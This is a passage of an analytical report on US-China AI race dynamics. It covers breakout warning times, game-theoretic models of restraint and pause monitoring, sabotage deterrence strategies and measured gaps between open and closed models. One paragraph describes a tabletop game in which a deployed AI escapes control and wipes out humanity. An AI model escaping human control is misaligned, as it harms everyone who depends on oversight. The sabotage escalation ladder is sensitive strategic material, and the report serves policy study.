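Both countries choose at the same moment, so neither gets any warning. Abraham and colleagues add time by repeating the game over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. A country can then respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating permanently from the next round. If a round lasts as long as it takes to notice and respond, its length is D + R.

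In the prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 8, ignoring profits from ordinary AI along the way, a country that abandons restraint can expect 56 if AGI arrives within the round and 42 if it doesn't, compared with 50 for continued restraint. Abandoning restraint is the better choice only if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival can react is above 57%. Fast detection and response can therefore sustain restraint even where a single round would produce a race. Abraham and colleagues add that the threat of punishment works only if countries can detect a rival's acceleration.

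These results bear on whether anyone should publish estimates of breakout time. Evidence that a rival is keeping to an agreement shortens the detection delay and supports restraint. A ranking of who is ahead may do harm in a close race. The effect of a breakout estimate depends on what governments believed before they read it. In the first example, a government that believes breakout takes 12 months will wait. If an institute publishes a sound estimate of 6 months, *p* rises from 12.5% to 37.5%, and the government does better by racing or attacking. Correcting a government's estimate from 6 months to 12 would make waiting the better choice again.

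A government considering a dash can read the same estimate. Pruet and colleagues warn that a better understanding of the strategic environment can encourage adventurism by making a state confident of victory. A published breakout time that is shorter than the rival's known response time could have that effect. It would be safer to publish the method and share current figures for particular developers only with governments and overseers able to act on them. But outsiders could not then check the figures, and each government would suspect the others of distorting theirs.

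### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They argue that a state's bid for dominance through AI threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the state keeps control of a vastly superior AI, the others are at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project, which the authors think would be fairly easy.

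"Superintelligence Strategy" ranks a state's options against a rival's AI project on an escalation ladder that begins with spying. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or quietly spoil a training run. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so some of this sabotage could pass for ordinary problems. Further steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

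Defending against all this would be difficult. No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a standard one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project before it is finished has little reason to start it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), does not require lengthy treaty negotiations, only a shared recognition of the situation.

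In the first example, the threat lowers *p* in two ways. It makes a dash less likely, and it shortens the response time because governments prepare their sabotage in advance. This is the best argument for the strategy, because it would work even between states that do not trust each other. It also depends on three things:

- Rivals must be able to see the dash. The authors' own example is a state-run superintelligence project in the American desert, which satellites could easily observe.
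- Everyone must know which activity will provoke sabotage. The authors describe the rungs of the ladder more precisely than the point at which a state should start climbing it, and they list the definition of escalation thresholds among the problems that have no tidy technical solution.
- Rivals need enough time to act. The authors suggest that fully automated AI research could fit a decade of progress into a year, and at that speed a detection delay of one month would let through ten months of progress at the old pace.

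Spoiling a training run does far less harm than starting a war, which makes the threat of sabotage believable but also makes a mistaken attack more tempting. Suppose the option of sabotage raises the value of acting now from 40 to 48. The government then gains by attacking once *p* exceeds 2/35, or about 6%. If half of all dashes would go unnoticed until too late, the threat of sabotage has to push the chance of a dash below about 11%. Otherwise, the government will do better to sabotage a rival that may be doing nothing unusual.

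### What a rival can see

An article in AI Frontiers questions whether rivals can see enough of each other's progress. Chips, computing capacity and data centres are visible but may be poor guides to progress, since new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model built with much less infrastructure than American frontier models needed. Watchers also have many places to cover, since by the article's count in August 2025 at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models, each with some degree of decentralisation.

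American intelligence might mistake a stockpile of chips for a dash when China was preparing a national cloud service, or it might miss a new model design altogether. A state also has reason to spread false information that understates its progress. Each side may then conclude that it should attack first, because a suspected breakthrough would lead its rival to attack. This first-strike version of the commitment problem can occur even if neither side has made a dash. Spying to reduce the uncertainty could make matters worse, because a spy who can measure a laboratory's progress can probably also steal its methods.

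Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since published a response to critics, and *Superintelligence Strategy* already contains some answers to this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could spy on most AI companies through an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Spies who read internal messages could learn about algorithms that satellite pictures can't show, which would solve part of the DeepSeek problem. The paper also argues that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, and it suggests that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complied. AI Frontiers replies that such tools do not yet exist and may arrive after the critical thresholds have passed. Inspections are the more promising answer, but a state that has to negotiate them still depends on agreement, which the threat of sabotage was meant to make unnecessary.

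Mazarr instead argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks the strategy reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on both sides' ability to retaliate after an attack, which made a first strike pointless, whereas sabotage under MAIM is itself a first strike.

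Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one state could impose its will. If he is right, the value of falling behind for a while in the example might be 35 rather than 15, and attacking would be the better choice only if *p* exceeded 67%. He proposes that the two governments promise not to pre-empt each other's progress, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies and AI infrastructure harder to disrupt. The covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would have to hit far fewer targets than the campaign Mazarr has in mind, so his first objection is strongest against open attack. His point about gradual progress weakens the case for every step on the escalation ladder, including covert sabotage.

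### Whether a faster race could be safer

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether speed is the danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. A state that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assumes the worst, and it may strike early to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other.

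Kreps concludes that moving through this period faster could be safer. She also expects AGI to help by forecasting how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Her argument assumes that AI development is open enough for governments and competing companies to follow benchmark results and the scale of training. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the uncertain period lasts ten years and carries a 3% risk of a serious crisis each year, for a total risk of 26%. Shortening the period to three years at the same annual risk cuts the total to 9%. But if haste raises the annual risk to 12%, the total over three years is 32%, which makes the faster race more dangerous than the slower one.

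Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, gives reasons to expect such a rise. He reports that outside testing of new models before release had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He blames part of the change on competition. He also forecast that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, Kreps's uncertain period would be much shorter than she assumed, with or without a deliberate effort to speed it up.

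In Kreps's argument, stability comes mostly from openness rather than speed. Faster development shortens breakout time, which also reduces warning time unless detection speeds up at least as much. She acknowledges that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She makes a persuasive case for publishing evaluations and tracking compute, both of which would also help in a slower race.

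### Restraint as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If winning could bring war, loss of control of the AI or the end of liberal democracy at home, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. This game has the same structure as the RAND game with a shared cost of 20. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

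How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. With the payoffs in the RAND table at a shared cost of 20, that chance must be more than 70%. At a shared cost of 8, a state should not hold back in a single round even if it is certain its rival will. Verification can therefore solve the problem only if both governments think the race is dangerous enough, or if they can detect and punish cheating in time.

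Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the wider economy, and because they think its energy use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe take nearly the opposite view of AI in general, arguing that its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that inspectors would need access to economic and military secrets. The two views are compatible if the dash is a single huge project at its own site, but Vaynman and Volpe's argument is stronger if the decisive step is a few more weeks of training at an ordinary commercial data centre.

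### What tabletop exercises have shown

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival close to superintelligence, so some researchers have asked people to act out the decision. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, with 12 players who included former officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. By 2027 in the game, human-level systems were within reach, and no team had spent anything on safety research that turn. One team eventually deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped control and wiped out humanity.

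Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied sessions of the same game and found, according to Katzke and Futerman, that states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Starting in 2022, the White House ran its own exercises under Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, in which officials played out American and Chinese moves. Sullivan told TIME about the meetings but didn't say how they ended, and the details are classified.

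The exercises show that experienced people can talk themselves into a race or a war under these rules, but they are poor evidence of how likely either is. The organisers of *Intelligence Rising* built the rules around their belief that powerful AI is near and probably dangerous. They admit that the game is a flawed tool for prediction, and Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris session, wanted players to leave with a sense of urgency. The Paris session also did not compare short warning times with long ones. A useful test would give many groups the same scenario, tell half of them that they had two months and the other half that they had a year, and count how often groups in each half attacked.

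### When a short warning time is dangerous

A short warning time is dangerous only if a breakout would be decisive. In the first example, even a certain breakout would not justify an attack if living under the rival is worth at least 40, the value of attacking. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, the loser of an AI race would still be well protected. The threat of nuclear retaliation also lowers the value of attacking, and in the example an attack worth less than 15 would never be justified.

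The danger also requires that a prompt response could work. If no countermeasure could stop a dash, extra months of warning would not help, and a frightened state would have reason to race from the start. A government can wait for better evidence if an attack would work as well next year as today. The pressure to act is greatest when a response would work now but may soon come too late. Hardening and dispersing data centres, as Mazarr recommends, makes a surprise attack less attractive, but it would also make a real dash harder to stop.

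Leaders have to believe both things, and their beliefs may be wrong. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Mazarr reports that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no expected moment of strategic defeat. While both governments believe that, even a very short warning time gives neither much reason to attack. If one of them starts to expect a sudden, decisive breakout that it could still prevent, it may attack even when the true warning time is long.

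## A model of response time during an AI pause

Two governments that fear each other's breakout could agree to pause development of more capable AI. Each would then want to know how long it had to react if the other cheated. Gan addresses this question with a two-part model. The first part calculates how fast a country that cheats would catch up with a rival that has stopped. The second determines whether, given that much time, both countries would pay to monitor each other and keep the agreement. The first part gives the most important result for warning time, which is that the time to respond can fall by more than half in two years even if both countries obey and the gap between their best models stays the same.

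### From a six-month lag to a twelve-month catch-up

The model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes several routes for diffusion. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and a laboratory that sees a rival succeed will put more effort into rebuilding the result. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

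In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, *a*. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, *δ*. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*₀, the gap then shrinks at a speed of *a* + *δG*, which falls as *G* falls. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

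The ratio *u* compares diffusion with own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, its lag was *G*₀ / (*a* + *δG*₀) months. Dividing one by the other gives

T* / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

With almost no diffusion the ratio is 1, so a follower with a six-month lag catches up in six months. For the same follower to take twelve months, *u* has to be about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress when the leader stops. The table shows such a case with a starting gap of 100 units.

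| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower covers 69 units in the first six months but needs another six months to cover the last 31, because by then it has little left to copy.

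Catch-up time is also harder to know than lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 calls lag the backward-looking gap and catch-up time the forward-looking gap, and points out that the second is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute and talent. Gan takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted. The lag is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI has measured, but the year is a judgement. Gan's calculation assumes that a six-month lag would take twelve months to close, and shows how much of the follower's progress would then have to come from diffusion. That share would be 94% with a lag of 4 months and 58% with a lag of 8 months.

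The full model builds on Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In it, the follower's own research speeds up as the follower gets more chips and better AI models. When the full model is fitted to the same two numbers, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

### Why the time shrinks during an honoured pause

Under the agreement in Gan's model, both countries stop trying to make their AI more capable. They continue safety research and keep installing chips, which they can use to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months, but the model assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so the capacity for research doubles every twelve months.

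A follower that cheats after complying for a year therefore starts with the same model and the same gap as on the first day, but its own research goes twice as fast, or four times as fast after two years. In the simple formula, doubling *a* cuts catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and quadrupling it cuts the time to 5.1. Gan's full simulation gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. Catch-up time falls less steeply than research speeds up because the follower's chips don't speed up diffusion.

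Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal any of this, because neither model changes. In Powell's theory of preventive war, one state's power visibly grows, but here the visible gap stays the same while the capacity to close it grows in data centres that the agreement allows. A government that judged its safety by the lag would conclude in month 24 that it was as secure as in month 0, even though it would have less than half as much time to respond.

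A fixed deadline for detection fails for the same reason. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any violation within a year, which seems adequate at the start. A violator that begins its dash in month 12 catches the leader 8.61 months later. Inspectors who find the violation after ten months are about six weeks too late, even though they met the deadline.

The AI Futures Project also warns about accumulated chips. Compute left idle under an international agreement could feed a very fast burst of progress once the agreement collapses, so its own plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction". A proposal from October 2026 would act earlier, by limiting the supply of chips suitable for training. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written for Mint by some of the people behind the proposal, explains that factories would switch to "inference-only"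 chips, which run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. Data centres would gradually retire the older chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the proposal's co-author Wesley Holliday describes using this approach for a pause of perhaps ten years.

In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 13.3. With no growth, catch-up time would be longer still and would stay the same from the first day to month 24. A shrinking stock of training chips would lengthen it further. The chip proposal therefore addresses the cause of the shrinking window, whereas better inspection only compensates for it. It would not remove the problem completely, because better training methods can run on existing chips. According to the proposal, the length of the pause would depend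 on how fast training becomes more efficient.

If the leader slows down alone, it can also stay ahead while its time to respond shrinks. In Gan's model, the leader normally uses half its compute to make its AI more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.85% and still finish first, but the follower would catch up just as the leader finished, in month 47. For most of the race, the leader's advantage would give it less and less time to respond.

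This complicates the AI Futures Project's recommendation that regulators slow development most in its late stages, when the danger is greatest. Gan simulates a monthly cap on risk that does this while a foreign follower doesn't slow down. The leader's catch-up time drops to as little as 1.5 months, and the chance of a global catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

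### What keeps both countries honest

In the second part of Gan's model, the two governments play a game at a single review date. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or dash in secret.

Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and another 4 to strategic control over the outcome. If two countries race, each gets half the value of control in expectation. A catastrophe destroys the value of both survival and control. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

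| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It makes a dash and the rival never answers | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival makes a dash | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5. Monitoring changes the choice because a country that discovers a dash in time will restart its own programme. The threat is believable because restarting gives that country 1.0 instead of 0.6, and it leaves the cheating country with 1.0 instead of 3.2.

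Discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* per month. If the response window is *w* months, the chance that a dash goes undiscovered until too late is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay as long as

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this value the temptation to break out, *ξ*. The monitoring needed to deter a dash is therefore *ξ*/*w*, which doubles when the window is halved.

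There is also a limit to what the countries will pay. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. That is one discovery every 18 months on average. Setting the required monitoring equal to the affordable maximum gives the shortest window that an agreement can survive:

critical window = 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

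In the main example, the leader restarts the moment it learns of a dash, so the response time is zero and the window equals the follower's catch-up time.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to a discovery that deters (months) | Cost of that monitoring | Value of cooperation after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
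| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a dash, but monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating, so both would rather race. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a US-China agreement, includes a five-year pause.

An affordable level of monitoring makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't guarantee it. If each government expects the other to cheat, both still race.

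At the start of the pause, detecting cheating takes 31 months on average, while breakout takes 12. Warning time based on the average detection delay is therefore −19 months. The agreement still holds because a would-be cheat cares about the chance of early discovery, and a 32% chance is enough to offset the appeal of winning.

A dash therefore has a 68% chance of success. This doesn't threaten the agreement as long as every government has the payoffs in the table and calculates correctly. But a government that valued an unanswered breakout at 4 instead of 3.2 could expect about 3.05 from a dash, compared with 2.5 from keeping the agreement.

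Reducing a dash's chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 discoveries a month and cost 5.2, more than three times the gain from cooperation. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a dash at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

The 68% also matters for crisis instability. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to attack, attacking became worthwhile once the chance of an unanswered breakout passed 29%. If 68% of dashes would succeed, attacking becomes worthwhile once the government thinks the chance of a dash is about 42%. Monitoring that is barely enough to deter cheating may therefore do little to reassure a government that already distrusts its rival.

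### What moves the date

Monitoring costs and response time both greatly affect how long the agreement in Gan's example can last. The table gives the last month in which both countries would still accept it.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate response | 1 month to respond | 2 months to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

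The calculation stops at month 31.8, so that entry does not mean cooperation fails then. The pause is due to end in month 36, and by month 31.8 the follower no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts as scheduled.

Each month of response time shortens the agreement by about four months, because a slower response requires a longer catch-up time, and around the middle of the pause catch-up time falls by about a quarter of a month every month. If deciding and restarting takes two months, an agreement that would otherwise have lasted more than a year and a half lasts less than a year. Iran's case suggests that an immediate response is unrealistic, since Heinonen expected the IAEA's board to need a week or two to take formal action even after an open violation.

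The growth rate of compute matters about as much. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the last supportable review would come in month 10.9. The length of the takeoff, Gan's term for the period from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, hardly matters. Lengthening it from 18 months to 36 moves the last supportable review only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

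Governments can also try to slow the follower directly. Halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. American companies are already trying to reduce diffusion. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic reports early evidence that its new safeguards have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

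An agreement can also last longer if it makes the pause safer. In the model, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspecting to check that it does, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Applying the same proportion to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting by comparison, and the countries can sustain more monitoring. Together, these shorten the critical window to 5.44 months and move the last review to month 25.5. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety work adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

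### Rivals that are nearly equal

When the leader stops, a follower that depends on it for most of its progress slows more than a follower with strong research of its own. To compare the two, Gan keeps the lag at six months and shifts the source of the follower's progress from diffusion to its own research.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Own research as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last supportable review (month) |
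|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 | never |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 | never |

All five followers have the same lag, so an observer who knew only the lag would give the same estimate for an agreement that could last a year and a half as for one that could never begin.

China may be closer to the second row than to the first. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Under Gan's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute does research 25% as fast. The first row's 13% corresponds to only 1.7% of the leader's compute. If the second row is more accurate, catch-up time at the start is about 9 months, well short of the AI Futures Project's figure of a year, and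 the last review comes in month 8.

This check is rough because it ignores differences in talent and data and assumes today's chips for a later period. ChinaTalk also concludes that China depends heavily on American work. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely.

When two countries are exactly level, catch-up time is useless as a measure, because any secret progress puts the cheat in front at once. Gan instead asks how big a secret lead would have to be to decide the contest. If a breakout needs as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in the first *Δ* months, and it starts in month *d* of the pause, it takes

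12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)] months

The twelves in the formula appear because research capacity doubles every 12 months. With *Δ* = 12, the window is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two, and the last supportable review is in month 12.4. With *Δ* = 6 the agreement never becomes acceptable, and with *Δ* = 18 it lasts until month 22.8.

Cheaper monitoring matters most when rivals are close. Halving the baseline cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader takes 4.4 months to catch up, so even that follower could enter an agreement.

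Unequal prospects also make the last review come earlier. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, so the last review would come in month 10.8. At 60%, it would come in month 2.9.

### How far to trust the dates

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a working paper by one economist, Gan, at Texas A&M University. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the result. Nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent replication. Readers can check the game by hand from the payoffs. The catch-up times after one and two years come from the simulation, but the simple formula gives similar values.

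The model's larger weakness is its inputs. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. If that cost doubles, an agreement that would have lasted more than 18 months never starts, so month 18.9 can't be used as a forecast for any real treaty. The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust, because it requires only that the follower does some research of its own and that its research capacity keeps growing.

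Gan calculates the follower's window but fixes the leader's at 12 months, which probably makes the date of the last review too late. Leaders can cheat too, and their compute also grows. If the leader's window starts at 12 months and shrinks as compute grows, it becomes the shorter of the two, and the last review moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Every finding in the game is true, and both countries see it. Real inspectors miss violations and raise false alarms. Suppose they had a 1% chance each month of reporting a violation that hadn't happened, and that any report restarted the race. The agreement would have a 17% chance of collapsing by month 18.9 even if both countries complied.

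An older branch of game theory handles such errors better. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has an incentive to break the rules. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) reports that Dresher and Kuhn began this work with arms-reduction treaties in mind. In Dresher's version, the inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods, and the other side counts the visits and cheats at most once. The other side can cheat safely after the last visit, so the inspector has to be unpredictable. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that discoveries arrive at a constant average rate, so a cheat learns nothing from past inspections.

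Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty extended these games to cases where the timeliness of detection matters. With Rothenstein, they also solved a version in which a single inspection can miss a violation or raise a false alarm and the inspector has a fixed goal for detection time, as the IAEA does. Gan instead ties the time limit to a physical quantity that keeps shrinking. A fuller model would combine unreliable inspections with a shrinking time limit.

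The game also assumes that overtaking is decisive, but in the 36-month run described earlier, the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. After overtaking, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. The dates therefore apply only if a country could do lasting damage with a temporary lead, for instance by using it against its rival before the rival regained the lead.

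The estimates of catastrophe risk also depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other country's AI. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it also finishes, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

If the game's chosen risks are replaced with those from Gan's simulation, no amount of monitoring would deter the follower from dashing. A race carries a 40% risk in the game, but a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk in the simulation, which uses the AI Futures Project's figures. At 80%, racing is worth 20% of 3, minus 0.8, or −0.2. Waiting is worth more than that as long as there is any chance of survival. A leader that discovered a dash would therefore let it go ahead, and the follower could work this out.

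Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the shrinking response window has made monitoring too expensive. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing for only about four months of a 36-month pause, and the parties would have to rely on trust for the first six.

Lowering the risk from full-speed development does not help. If that risk is 25%, the leader would respond to a dash from the first day, but the countries would gain so little from avoiding a race that they would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

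## Measured gaps between developers and the pace at which they close

Gan's dates are based on an assumed six-month lag between the leader and the follower. Several organisations measure such lags by giving released models the same tests and comparing release dates. Their recent results range from about three to seven months, and much of the spread comes from the choice of test.

### How far behind the followers are

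The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the index to compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag between that date and the day in question averaged four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

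The "not clearly better" test is lenient. Epoch recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled scores and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. That figure fits the 8-point gap better. The leading score rose from about 142 in February 2025 to 159 in April 2026, or roughly 15 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take a little over six months.

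The result is also a rough estimate of the gap between the United States and China, because the best open models in those months were Chinese and China's closed models scored about the same. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November, so the American frontier had passed Kimi's level about five months before Kimi's release. Epoch's older average for the US–China gap was seven months, and ChinaTalk estimated six to seven.

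The lag also depends on the skill being tested. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability with 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations.

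For people who defend computer networks, this lag is a warning time. When a developer releases a closed model, they learn what attackers will soon be able to run without safeguards, and they have until an open model catches up to prepare. AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate of the cyber gap, from October 2026, of six to seven months. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap is widening.

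| Test | Date | Lag of open models (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | January – May 2026 | 4 |
| The same, stricter comparison | January – May 2026 | 6 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 |
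| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 |

All these figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

### Who is in front

The leading American companies are much closer together. In Epoch AI's table of scores, GPT-5 gave OpenAI the lead in August 2025, and Google overtook it on 18 November. OpenAI regained the lead on 11 December, lost it again on 19 February 2026 and took it back on 5 March. Google's two leads lasted 23 and 14 days.

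The last three changes in the lead were each by about one point or less, while the uncertainty range for a single model's score is at least 10 points wide, so some of them may not have been real. They are still a problem for any definition of breakout that requires only overtaking a rival. That definition would count four breakouts in seven months, none of which decided the race. An overseer who treated each new record as the end of a dash would raise the alarm every few weeks.

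### Shares of compute

A country's computing capacity is a rough guide to how fast it could develop AI if it tried. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion article in The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe writes that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. He cites no source, so the figures are best taken as order-of-magnitude estimates.

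They imply an American advantage of five to one, far smaller than the sixteen to one that the think tank IFP estimated for the top laboratories. Both estimates can be right if China spreads its chips over more companies and uses. In Gan's model, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute needs about 9 months to close a six-month lag. A fifth of the leader's compute would give it 45% of the leader's research speed and cut the time to about 7.5 months. A government could therefore shorten its catch-up time by concentrating chips it already has, without changing the country's chip count.

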